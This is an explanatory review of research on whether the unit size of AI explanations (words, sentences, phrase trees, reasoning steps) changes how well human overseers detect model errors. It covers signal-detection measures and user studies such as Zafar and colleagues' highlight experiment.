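# Does explanation granularity change whether human overseers catch model errors?

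## What is explanation granularity, and how is error-catching measured?

Explanation granularity is the size of the units that an explanation of an AI system's output marks or scores. A unit can be a word, a phrase, a sentence, a step of reasoning, a concept that people have a name for, or the whole answer. Much of the work on explaining text models has used small units because the models process text in tokens, each usually a word or part of one. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) call small units a convenient first choice, but not always the most effective one.

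A person who checks a model's work reads each output and any explanation that comes with it, then accepts or rejects the output. The size of the units in the explanation might change how many wrong outputs the person catches, or it might only change how much the person trusts the model. The difference matters legally because laws and guidelines in many countries now call for human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that such oversight depends on people detecting errors reliably.

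Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI with limited human effort, especially when the systems may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the first part of that definition to Amodei and colleagues (2016) and the second to Bowman and colleagues (2022). Once a system is in use, the supervisor is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). A supervisor who cannot redo the work has to rely on the explanation.

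### One wrong answer at seven levels

In this invented example, a sentiment classifier, which sorts texts into positive and negative, labels a film review positive: "The trailer promised a brilliant, moving thriller. The film is not even close. I left after an hour." The table gives a possible explanation of that mistake at each level. The scores are also made up, and a plus sign means the unit pushed the model towards "positive".

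| Level | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Words | "brilliant" +0.9, "moving" +0.6, "promised" +0.1, "not" −0.3, "even" +0.1, "close" +0.1, "left" −0.2 |
| Phrases | "a brilliant, moving thriller" +1.5; "not even close" −0.1 |
| Sentences | First sentence +1.6, second −0.1, third −0.2 |
| Tree of phrases | "even close" +0.2 joins "not" −0.3 to form "not even close" −0.1, and so on up to the full review at +1.3 |
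| Reasoning steps | 1. The reviewer calls the film brilliant and moving. 2. Those are words of praise. 3. So the review is positive. |
| Concepts | Praise: present. Disappointment: absent. |
| Whole answer | "Positive, 79% confident" |

Anyone who reads all three sentences will spot this error without help. The explanation matters more when the document is ten pages long or the reader does not know the subject, and each row gives the reader different information. The word scores show that "brilliant" influenced the prediction most, but not that the praise was for the trailer. The sentence scores include that context but do not show which words in the sentence counted.

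The tree, usually called a hierarchical explanation, scores small units and the larger groups they combine into. Here it shows that adding "not" to "even close" barely moved the score, so the model seems to have missed the idiom. A concept-level explanation uses features that people have names for, and a reader could immediately object that the text does express disappointment. Step 1 of the reasoning trace is false, and a reader can check it against the text, but a reasoning trace may not accurately record how the model reached its answer. The last row gives only a number, which doesn't show a reader where to look for an error.

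These are guesses about how readers might use each format. Whether people catch more errors with one format than another has to be tested, and plausible guesses like these have often turned out wrong in experiments.

### The unit and the score are separate choices

The rows of the table also differ in what they report about the unit. The word scores describe how the input affected the model, while the confidence figure describes the output. Studies of granularity often change both the unit and the type of information reported about it.

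Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) present a formal scheme for linking a model's output to sources in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Their "attributable unit" is a stretch of the output with a start and an end position, so it can cover one clause or the entire answer. A separate function, the "evaluator", takes a unit and a source and returns a score. A designer can change either the unit or the evaluator without changing the other.

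The experiments often use three kinds of score. Influence scores measure how much a piece of text contributed to the output. An influence score for part of an input is usually called an attribution, although some researchers use that word for citations. SHAP, a common method for computing attributions, removes words in many combinations and estimates how much each word adds to the model's score. Support scores measure whether a source backs up what the model wrote. Uncertainty scores measure how uncertain the model is about a word, a step or the whole answer.

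Worledge and colleagues use the question "What is the diameter of the moon?", to which the right answer is 3,475 kilometres. Suppose a model answers 3,745. The unit is the same short string for every type of score. An influence score might point to a training document with the digits swapped. A support score, checked against a good encyclopaedia, would be zero. A doubt score could be high or low, depending on how often the model had met the wrong figure. Only the support score exposes the error here, and it depends on the encyclopaedia being right.

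Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, distinguish whether a source could support a claim from whether it caused the claim. Readers can easily mistake a score for one as a score for the other, because a citation after a sentence looks like a record of where the sentence came from. The paper examined the internals of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, and found that its decision to attach a citation depended heavily on shallow cues, such as the same name appearing in both the question and the document. The citation can therefore be correct even when the model recalled the answer from training. That may not matter much to someone checking for errors, as long as the source is good, but it matters a great deal to someone who treats the citation as evidence that the model used the document.

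An influence score has the opposite weakness. It can be perfectly accurate about the model's behaviour even when the model's answer is wrong, as the +0.9 score for "brilliant" is in the film review.

### Detection, false alarms and the measures around them

Studies can measure error-catching by giving people a mix of right and wrong outputs and asking them to flag the wrong ones. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs people flag or reject, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs they flag or reject. A study needs both, because someone who flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) make this point about job tests that let candidates use an AI assistant, arguing that counting only the errors caught rewards suspicion. They propose including true but surprising statements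 alongside the errors and scoring how people handle those too.

Over-reliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. When people can only accept or reject an output, the over-reliance rate is 100% minus the detection rate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) pairs over-reliance with under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice, which is the same as a false alarm.

Agreement is how often a person's final answer matches the model's, whether the model is right or wrong. Many studies report it because it needs no further analysis. On its own, it is nearly useless for judging oversight because it rises whether people accept more correct answers or more wrong ones.

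Localisation is a stricter measure because it requires the person to identify where the error is. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) separately scores whether participants judged the reasoning correctly and whether they found the exact wrong step. This distinction matters especially for granularity because a person can reject a wrong answer on a hunch, and a finer-grained explanation might help them say why it is wrong without making them more likely to reject it.

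### Separating skill from readiness to accept

Two groups can have different detection rates for two quite different reasons. One group may be better at telling wrong from right. Or it may just be quicker to flag. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1950s for tasks such as picking out a faint tone, gives a separate number to each:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

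c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The first, d′ (read "d-prime"), measures sensitivity, or how well a person tells wrong outputs from right ones. The second is the response criterion, c, which measures the person's readiness to accept or reject outputs. With the formulas in this form, a positive c means a tendency to accept and a negative c a tendency to flag. The meaning of the sign depends on what a study treats as the signal. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats correct advice as the signal, so a negative c there means a tendency to accept.

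The function z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1, and 16% becomes about −1. The conversion stretches the ends of the scale, so going from 50% to 55% adds 0.13, while going from 94% to 99% adds 0.77. This fits the experience that the last few errors are the hardest to catch.

The formulas are based on a model in which each output makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree. Wrong outputs raise more suspicion on average than correct ones, but suspicion varies within each group, and the two groups overlap. The reviewer flags an output when their suspicion passes a cutoff. The measure d′ is the distance between the two groups' averages, and c is how far the cutoff is from the midpoint between them.

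In an invented example, two groups each judge 100 wrong and 100 right answers, one using interface A and the other interface B.

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged, of 100 | 70 | 55 |
| Right answers flagged, of 100 | 20 | 10 |
| z(detection rate) | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −0.84 | −1.28 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.37 | 1.41 |
| Criterion, c | 0.16 | 0.58 |
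| Overall accuracy if 90% of answers are right | 79% | 86.5% |
| Errors missed | 30% | 45% |

The d′ values for A and B differ by only 0.04, far less than the sampling error, which is around 0.3 for samples of this size if the judgements are independent. B mainly makes people more accepting, which is why A looks clearly better on detection rates alone.

The accuracy row shows how a study could praise B anyway. In normal use most answers are right, say 90%. Out of 1,000 answers, users of A then miss 30 errors and wrongly flag 180 correct answers, and users of B miss 45 and wrongly flag 90. B has the higher overall accuracy and lets half as many errors again go through. Someone who accepted everything unread would score 90% and beat both. (A has the higher accuracy only when more than 40% of the answers are wrong.)

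Which interface is preferable depends on costs. Moving from B to A catches 15 more errors per 1,000 answers and adds 90 false alarms, so A is worth having if a missed error costs more than six times as much as a false alarm. Peh and colleagues give the general rule for the best cutoff:

β* = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [(V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M)]

Here β* is how many times more likely a wrong output must be than a right one to produce a given impression before flagging the output is worthwhile. V_CR and V_H are the values of accepting a correct output and catching a wrong one, and C_FA and C_M are the penalties for a false alarm and a miss. If correct decisions carry no extra value, a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 90% of outputs are right, then β* is 9 × 1/9 = 1. The best cutoff is then midway, at c = 0, and the users of both interfaces are too accepting. Peh and colleagues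 treat over-reliance as a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar distinction with a different method, separating how often people follow a recommendation from how well they tell the cases apart.

The formulas assume that people's impressions of right and wrong outputs follow bell curves of equal spread. They also fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. This happens often when each participant sees only a handful of errors. The standard correction adds 0.5 to the number flagged and 1 to the total, so a person who catches 4 out of 4 errors gets a rate of 4.5/5, or 90%. This makes z finite, but an estimate based on four errors is still imprecise.

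When people rate their confidence instead of answering yes or no, researchers can use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60 for people who read language models' ordinary explanations of their answers.

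### Trust, preference and prediction are different things

To measure error detection, researchers need a set of model answers that they know to be right or wrong, with enough wrong ones among them. Asking people which explanation they trust or prefer is a much easier and common shortcut. Another is asking them to predict the model's output, on the assumption that people who can do this understand the model and will notice its errors.

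Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested these shortcuts with photographs of meals. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, judged whether the fat content of a plate was above a given percentage. It explained its decisions with either four photographs of plates it treated as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decisions and were right 64% of the time with either explanation. In another, people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them received the AI's advice with each kind of explanation in turn. Most of these 65 people preferred the ingredient list (63%) and trusted it more (65%). But when the advice was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with the list and 63% with the photographs.

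The prediction task showed no difference between the two explanations, while preference and trust favoured the list and detection favoured the photographs. Preferences were also inconsistent, since most people in the prediction experiment preferred the photographs. The group averages give a d′ of roughly 1.1 for the photographs and 0.8 for the list, with a more accepting criterion for the list. This calculation is crude because it pools people who may differ a lot, but it suggests that readiness to accept does not fully explain the list's lower detection rate. The two explanations differ in content as well as form, so the experiment does not show which size of unit is better.

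An explanation can make people better at predicting a model's output but worse at correcting its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple statistical model. Some saw the model's inner workings and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw a transparent model with just two inputs were best at predicting its output. But in the first experiment and two of the follow-ups, people with a transparent model were worse at correcting the large mistakes it made on unusual apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms.

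### What a clean comparison must hold fixed

Researchers can attribute a difference in detection to the size of the unit only if they keep everything else about the explanation the same, but five other things tend to vary.

- Content. Both groups should judge the same outputs with the same errors in them. The apartment experiments are a good model: everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, and only the presentation of the model varied.
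- Method of scoring. A sentence's attribution can come from adding up the scores of its words, or from removing whole sentences and watching the model's score, and Zafar and colleagues describe both routes. If the word scores come from one method and the sentence scores from another, a difference between the groups may reflect the quality of the scores.
- Display. Two online experiments in *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2023), on checking information that an AI system had extracted, changed how well people detected errors by changing only what they read beforehand or how the screen presented the information. Colour on words and a diagram of reasoning steps differ in just this way.
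- Length. Steyvers and colleagues compared long explanations, typically of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, with bare statements of confidence of about nine words. People were more confident in the answers that came with long explanations, but no better at telling right from wrong (AUC 0.54 against 0.57). Zafar and colleagues dealt with one version of this problem by highlighting about 10% of the text whether the unit was a word or a sentence.
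- Interactivity. A format that people can click through may help because it slows them down. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning* compares reasoning in ordinary running text with three interactive formats, so any advantage of those formats could come from the arrangement of the steps or from the clicking.

Few experiments manage all five, and some researchers think experiments should not be designed to. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) kept the answers identical across levels but let the scoring method and the display vary. They reasoned that each level has its own methods in practice, and that a uniform design would force some of those methods into a poor form. That is a fair defence if the aim is to choose between existing products, but it leaves open whether the level, the scoring method or the display produced the result.

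## Do people judge better from highlighted sentences than from highlighted words?

Zafar and colleagues, who ran the most direct comparison, favour sentence highlights. People who saw sentence highlights labelled texts slightly more accurately than people who saw word highlights, but the difference could be due to chance, and the model was right about nearly all texts of the kind the study used. Software also calculates the scores behind the two kinds of highlight differently, which affects how far people can trust them.

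### From word scores to sentence scores

When SHAP removes words from a text, a marker for an unknown word fills each gap. To see how it arrives at a score, imagine starting from a blank text and putting the words back one at a time, in every possible order. A word's SHAP score is the average change in the model's score at the moment that word returns:

φ(w) = average over all orders of [f(earlier words and w) − f(earlier words)]

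Here f is the model's score for the class it predicted. Suppose a classifier scores the invented review "Dull and slow. Avoid." for "negative", giving 0.2 when all the words are removed and 0.8 when any one of "dull", "slow" and "avoid" is present. If the words are put back one at a time, "dull" is put back before the other two in a third of the possible orders and raises the score by 0.6. In the rest it adds nothing, because the score is already 0.8, so its average contribution is 0.2. "Slow" and "avoid" also get 0.2, and "and" gets 0. These add up to 0.6, the full rise from 0.2 to 0.8.

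Integrated gradients needs access to the inside of the model, where each word is a list of numbers. The method starts from a blank text and moves those numbers towards their real values in small steps (Zafar and colleagues used 300). At each step it measures how strongly the model's score responds to a small change in each word. A word's score is its average response multiplied by the distance its numbers travelled:

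φᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

In the formula, x is the real text, x̄ is the blank one, and α is the fraction of the way between them. Suppose each word is a single number that goes from 0 to 1, and the model's score is the product of two such numbers. The response to the first word then equals the current value of the second, which averages 0.5 along the way. Each word gets a score of 0.5, and the word scores again add up to the total change in the model's score, which is 1.

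In the invented review, summing the SHAP scores of the words gives the sentence "Dull and slow" 0.4 and "Avoid" 0.2. If SHAP removes whole sentences instead, whichever sentence is restored first raises the score by 0.6 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.3. The sentence scores therefore depend on the method, even with the same model and text. With integrated gradients, Zafar and colleagues could only sum word scores.

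Dropping whole sentences also makes the calculation much smaller. Each word can be kept or dropped, so a text of T words has 2^T possible subsets, while a text of M sentences has 2^M. The film reviews in the study averaged 232 words and 10 sentences, which gives about 7 × 10^69 subsets of words but only 1,024 subsets of sentences. SHAP software normally tries about 2,000 to 2,500 subsets for a text of this length, enough to cover all the sentence subsets but only a tiny fraction of the word subsets. The advantage fades as texts get longer, since the Wikipedia articles averaged 117 sentences, which still gives about 10^35 subsets.

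### The experiment on film reviews and Wikipedia articles

Zafar and colleagues recruited crowd workers on Toloka, a paid site for labelling data, and randomly assigned them to see no highlights, highlighted words or highlighted sentences. One set of workers judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and another judged whether Wikipedia articles had a promotional or neutral tone. Each person labelled 50 texts, so the 2,150 judgements on reviews came from about 43 people and the 1,950 on Wikipedia articles came from about 39.

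The highlights came from BERT, a language model that the researchers had trained for each task. They highlighted the highest-scoring words or sentences first and stopped at 10% of the text, cutting a sentence short if it ran over. For an average review, that came to 23 words scattered through the text or roughly one sentence.

| | No highlights | Words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews: accuracy | 87% | 80% | 84% |
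| Reviews: minutes for 50 texts | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Reviews: bits per second | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| Wikipedia: accuracy | 62% | 61% | 65% |
| Wikipedia: minutes for 50 texts | 38 | 52 | 34 |
| Wikipedia: bits per second | 0.0014 | 0.0007 | 0.0018 |

The rows in bits per second combine accuracy and speed. They give the information a person's labels carry about the true labels, divided by the average time per text. Someone who labelled an even mix of reviews perfectly, at 42 seconds each, would score about 0.024, and someone who guessed would score 0.

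Zafar and colleagues conclude that sentences lead to "significantly better human intelligibility" than words, but their own tests of accuracy don't support "significantly". They made three pairwise comparisons per task, so they lowered the significance threshold from the usual 0.05 to 0.017. The comparison of words with sentences gave p = 0.03 on reviews and p = 0.10 on Wikipedia, both above that threshold. On Wikipedia, even the overall test across the three groups showed no reliable difference (p = 0.19).

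Those p-values are probably too small as well. The tests treat every judgement as independent, but each person made 50, and some people are better at the task than others. If each person's judgements had a correlation of only 0.05 with one another, the 1,400 judgements behind the words-against-sentences comparison on reviews would carry about as much information as 400 independent ones.

The time saving on Wikipedia looks large, at 34 minutes against 52, but times varied widely, with standard deviations of 19 and 27 minutes in groups of about 15 and 12 people. A rough calculation from those figures gives a p-value of about 0.07. A saving of that size would matter in practice if it is real, and a larger study could easily test it.

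The clearest result on reviews is that people judged worse with word highlights than with none. The overall test was significant (p = 0.001), and the biggest gap was between no highlights (87%) and word highlights (80%). People also did worse with sentence highlights than with none, but that difference could be due to chance. Zafar and colleagues suggest that highlights may help only on harder tasks, such as the Wikipedia one. This is possible, but the study has only two tasks, and they differ in many ways besides difficulty.

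People may also misread word highlights. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, a 2022 study of crowd workers, found that the length of a word and of its sentence changed how important the word seemed to readers, even though the display stated its importance. Those displays showed degrees of importance, whereas Zafar and colleagues either highlighted a word or left it plain, so the same distortions may not apply.

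The bigger problem for oversight is that the experiment barely tests whether people catch model errors. BERT was right on 92% of reviews and 94% of Wikipedia articles in testing, so a typical set of 50 texts would contain three or four mistakes. The workers also labelled the texts themselves without seeing the model's answer, so they had nothing to accept or reject. When BERT was wrong, its highlights would have tended to favour the wrong label, but Zafar and colleagues did not report those texts separately. The results therefore include no detection or false-alarm rates.

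### Are sentence scores more stable?

Zafar and colleagues also argue for sentences because their scores are more stable. They trained pairs of models that differed only in their random starting values, then compared the top-scoring 25% of words or sentences in each pair. With BERT on film reviews, the top sentences were identical in 53% of cases, while the top words never were. For all four models tested, top sentences overlapped more than top words on film reviews and medical abstracts, but less on Wikipedia.

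Another test compared explanations of a trained model with explanations of one whose upper layers the researchers had filled with random numbers. A good explanation should change completely between the two. Sentences had the lower overlap in 10 of 12 combinations, and with BERT on reviews the top sentences had nothing in common 49% of the time, against 8% for words. But this comparison favors sentences, because a review has so few of them that two selections can easily differ by chance. Two random picks of 2 sentences out of 10 share nothing 62% of the time, and picks of 3 share nothing 29% of the time, while two random picks of 58 words out of 232 would almost always overlap.

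The most one-sided result came from repeated runs of SHAP on the same text and model, where sentences were more consistent than words in all 12 combinations. One would expect this, because the software can try nearly every subset of sentences but has to sample subsets of words. When Zafar and colleagues instead summed word scores to get sentence scores, words were more consistent in 8 of the 12. So the stability comes mainly from dropping whole sentences when computing the scores, and a product that computes word scores and merely displays them by sentence would not gain it. Integrated gradients can only score sentences by summing word scores, and with this method words also did better than sentences in 10 of 12 comparisons with the untrained model.

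Word scores were better than sentence scores at locating what the model had relied on. Zafar and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring words or sentences one by one until BERT changed its prediction. On reviews, they had to delete 15% of the text when deleting words and 61% when deleting sentences, compared with 38% and 57% on Wikipedia. Part of the gap is unavoidable, since deleting a sentence also removes words that made no difference. But someone who wants to know why a model made a mistake may learn more from the words, even if sentences are easier to read.

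### Letting the reader choose the unit

A designer can choose a different unit for each text. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets users split a text into words, sentences or paragraphs and then separate out any phrase they like. The tool removes different combinations of these segments, collects ten answers from the language model for each combination, and uses SHAP to score each segment.

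In their example, GPT-4o mini has to decide whether to recommend a restaurant that serves only steak tartare to a customer who loves steak but won't eat raw meat. It correctly decides against it. Sentence scores highlight the two relevant sentences, but they don't show whether the model used the fact that tartare is the only dish. The user then makes "signature and only dish" a separate segment, which gets a high score. This example is a good argument for starting with sentences and splitting them into smaller segments where a question remains.

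The user study had two stages. First, ten people, six of them with machine-learning experience, made explanations with the tool. The experienced users rated its ease of use at 5.0 out of 7 and the novices at 3.0, but both groups found it helpful for understanding the model (5.8 and 6.3 respectively). Then four experts compared these explanations with those from two automatic methods, PartitionSHAP and MExGen. PartitionSHAP groups neighbouring tokens. MExGen, introduced in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024), scores large units first and then splits a few of them into smaller ones, an idea similar to trees of phrases. The experts chose the hand-made explanation as the most helpful 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%.

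These results are preferences from very few people. One of the five tasks used prompts with deliberate errors, and there the experts split evenly between the hand-made explanations and PartitionSHAP. Boyle and colleagues did not count how many of the errors anyone found. Choosing the unit by hand is also risky, because people may divide the text to fit the reasoning they expect. The tool is meant to limit this risk by showing how quickly the model's answer changes as the top-scoring segments are removed. In the restaurant example, that measure of accuracy rose from 0.77 with whole sentences to 0.96 with the finer segments.

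### What happens when the prediction is wrong

No later study appears to have shown one group word highlights and another sentence highlights for the same wrong predictions, then counted the errors each group caught. The closest evidence comes from comparisons of words with phrases, and the two most useful experiments predate the one by Zafar and colleagues.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, chose product reviews and scientific abstracts, half of which the model had misclassified. In the task closest to error-catching, people saw an uncertain prediction with its probability, plus up to three fragments for it and three against it. They guessed the true class without seeing the text. A confident right answer earned 1 point, a confident wrong one lost 1, and hesitant answers counted half.

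Two of the explanation methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT, had word and phrase versions. Both methods score words by tracing the model's output back through the network, and the score for a phrase of two to four words was the sum of its word scores. Comparing the two versions isolates the effect of the unit unusually well because the scoring method stays the same. The table also includes randomly chosen fragments.

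| Average score | Reviews, model right | Reviews, model wrong | Abstracts, model right | Abstracts, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, words | 0.50 | −0.54 | 0.33 | −0.44 |
| LRP, phrases | 0.60 | −0.43 | 0.60 | −0.26 |
| DeepLIFT, words | 0.47 | −0.53 | 0.28 | −0.44 |
| DeepLIFT, phrases | 0.59 | −0.49 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Random words | 0.53 | −0.43 | 0.32 | −0.30 |
| Random phrases | 0.54 | −0.55 | 0.29 | −0.25 |

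Under both methods, people scored higher with phrases than with words, whether the model was right or wrong. This looks like a small gain in skill, because if phrases had only made people more accepting of the model's predictions, scores would have fallen where the model was wrong. But every score in the "model wrong" columns is negative, which means that people still tended to choose a wrong class. On those wrong predictions, they did about as well with random fragments as with the best chosen ones.

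One of their examples suggests why. The model had labelled a computer science abstract as physics, and LRP identified phrases such as "derive policy gradients" as evidence for physics. A participant recognised the phrase as computer science and confidently corrected the label. A random phrase from the same abstract could also have revealed the subject, so the benefit may come from seeing more of the text. If so, it would shrink or disappear for a reader who can see the whole text.

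In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020), participants saw the whole text of a comment and estimated what share of people would find it toxic, choosing among four ranges. They had advice from a model that was right only 37.5% of the time. Each version of the experiment had 80 participants. Participants were right 51.8% of the time with toxic keywords highlighted, 52.6% with the single most toxic passage, 52.4% with every passage the model considered toxic, and 52.5% with the model's advice but no highlights. Their agreement with the model also hardly differed between versions.

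The experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, so the unit of highlighting is unlikely to have a large effect on this task, but the experiment could have missed a smaller one. The keywords came from a separate, simpler model, and the model rated about half of the comments as non-toxic, so those had little or no highlighting in any version.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, also found no significant difference when they replaced several short phrases chosen by software with one passage chosen by a person. The AI in their sentiment tasks was wrong on 16% of reviews. Because they changed both the type of highlight and who chose it, a benefit from one change could have offset a harm from the other.

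More recent studies include wrong predictions but do not compare how well people detect them with highlighted words and with highlighted sentences. *PromptExp* (2024) presents a tool that can score words, sentences or larger parts of a prompt. Researchers showed ten developers four sentences, told them that each had been misclassified, and asked them to rate explanations of the mistakes. In 27 of 40 ratings, the developers agreed that the explanation helped them understand the mistake, but these ratings do not show whether they would have detected it themselves.

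The most encouraging result for larger units comes from translation. Briakou, Goyal and Carpuat (2023), in *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting*, marked pairs of phrases whose meanings differed between a text and its translation. These highlights helped people detect critical errors in Portuguese-to-English machine translations, compared with no highlights. The phrases also matched passages marked by human annotators in English and French, scoring 62 and 64 out of 100, while word scores from SHAP reached 41 and 39, slightly worse than random highlighting. However, no group in the user studies worked with word highlights. The phrases also marked the mismatch between the two texts, which is where a translation error would be, and this may explain the benefit more than the size of the unit does.

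## Do hierarchies of phrases reveal a model's mistakes?

Phrases had a small advantage over single words in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's experiment. A hierarchical explanation shows scores for both in one tree. These trees have helped researchers work out why a model made a particular mistake. We don't yet know whether they help people notice mistakes, because the human experiments asked participants to do other things, such as choosing between two models or ranking displays by trust.

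*Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) uses the phrase "not very good" to show that single-word scores leave out how words combine. "Very" strengthens "good", and "not" then reverses the result. The table gives invented scores for a model that interprets the phrase correctly. A plus sign means positive sentiment.

| Group | Model's score for the group | Sum of the word scores |
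|---|---|---|
| "not" | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| "very" | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| "good" | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| "very good" | +1.6 | +1.1 |
| "not very good" | −1.2 | +0.6 |

The three words add up to a positive score for a negative phrase. SHAP's word scores would add up correctly, but only by spreading the reversal over the individual words. Other methods can also make it look as if the model misread a word. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "not interesting". Occlusion, which hides a word and measures how the model's score changes, marks "interesting" as negative there, because the text becomes less negative without it. Someone who sees that score could easily conclude that the model wrongly treats "interesting" as a negative word.

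Readers don't interpret each word's score independently. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), lay readers judged how important a single word, such as "York" in "New York", was to a model. The scores of neighbouring words biased their answers, and the bias probably depended on whether the words formed a phrase. A tree of phrases at least gives the phrase its own score.

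### How the tree is built

Singh and colleagues call their method agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD). It relies on contextual decomposition, an earlier method that can score any group of words by splitting the model's score in two:

β(x) + γ(x) = g(x)

Here x is the text, and g(x) is the model's score for a class before the model converts it into a probability. β(x) is the part of that score due to the chosen group of words, and γ(x) is the remainder. The method makes this split at every layer of the network and passes both parts to the next.

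Suppose one unit in a layer receives +3 from the group, −1 from the rest of the text, and a constant of +0.8 that the network always adds. ACD divides the constant in proportion to the sizes of the two inputs, so the group gets three quarters of it. That makes β 3.6 and γ −0.8, which add up to the unit's total of 2.8. Many networks then turn negative totals into 0. ACD applies this rule to β alone and assigns the rest of the unit's output to γ, so the two parts still add up to that output.

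With a score available for any group, ACD builds the tree from the bottom:

1. Score every word on its own.
2. Put the highest-scoring groups into the tree.
3. Extend each of those groups by one neighbouring word, and rank the new groups by how much the extra word changed the score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the tree covers the whole sentence.

In the example, "good" goes in first and scores 1.0. Adding "very" raises the score to 1.6, and adding "not" then lowers it to −1.2. The change in step 3 is only a rough measure of interaction because it includes the new word's own score. Of the 0.6 that "very" adds, 0.1 is its own score and 0.5 comes from the combination. Jin and colleagues define the interaction as the score of the combined phrase minus the scores of both parts, which is 0.5 here.

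### What a tree can show about a mistake

Singh and colleagues applied ACD to an LSTM, a type of network that processes text one word at a time and was common before today's language models. The LSTM classified film reviews with 86% accuracy. One reviewer wrote that a great ensemble cast can't lift a heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary, and the LSTM misclassified the review as positive.

The tree showed that the model had scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and the rest, from "n't lift" onwards, as negative. Both scores are correct. The model went wrong only when it combined the two phrases, and Singh and colleagues suggest that it had wrongly learned a positive interaction between them. With word scores alone, a developer might have blamed "great" and tried to correct how the model handles that word.

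The wrong sign at the join doesn't prove an interaction, though. If the first phrase scored +2 and the second −1, addition alone would give +1, so the developer would need to compare the sizes of the scores as well as their signs. The tree is also more useful for explaining this error than for noticing it, since the review is plainly negative.

A tree can also point to mistakes the model has not made yet. In a photograph that an image classifier correctly labelled "puck", ACD showed that the network separated "puck" from the other likely labels only after the patch showing the puck merged with a patch showing a player's skates. A person who saw this could reasonably expect mistakes on a puck photographed on its own. This is a single example, chosen as an illustration, and nobody tested whether people draw that conclusion.

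Tsang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Can I Trust You More?*, looked for faults that recur across many sentences. Their method, Mahé, creates variants of a sentence, records the classifier's output for each, and trains a small neural network to imitate those outputs. It then extracts word interactions from this network, so it can link words that are far apart. ACD cannot link such words until one of its groups includes both.

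Tsang and colleagues applied their explanation method, Mahé, to a sentiment classifier and found that the combinations "too" with "bad" and "only" with "worse" consistently pushed the result towards positive. They treated this as a fault. When they retrained the model to reverse the effect of a combination in one sentence, it nearly always reversed in the other sentences too, and test accuracy fell by an average of 1.5%.

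Such scores are easy to misread, because Mahé's interaction score is only what is left after subtracting the words' separate scores. "Bad" with "worst" also had a positive score in about 42 of 44 sentences, probably because one strongly negative word already makes the model nearly certain that the sentence is negative, so a second adds less than it would alone. In that case, the positive score corrects for counting the same evidence twice, and the model has made no mistake.

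### Can people pick the better of two models?

Singh and colleagues also tested ACD with 11 graduate students at their university, who had all taken a machine learning class. The students had to say which was more accurate, a normal model or a copy that the researchers had damaged by shuffling some of its weights. The damage lowered accuracy from 86% to 80% on film reviews, from 98% to 80% on handwritten digits, and from 43% to 32% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

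For each comparison, the students saw explanations of two predictions from each model. The explanations came from ACD, contextual decomposition without the tree, integrated gradients or occlusion. Every student made 36 comparisons, with three sets of examples for each method and kind of data.

On film reviews, students did significantly better with ACD than with integrated gradients or occlusion, but not significantly better than with contextual decomposition. The last comparison is the most relevant, because ACD uses the same kind of score as contextual decomposition and adds the tree. The experiment was too small to settle that comparison, with only 33 judgements per method for each kind of data. If those judgements were independent, a gap between two methods had to reach about 20 percentage points to be significant.

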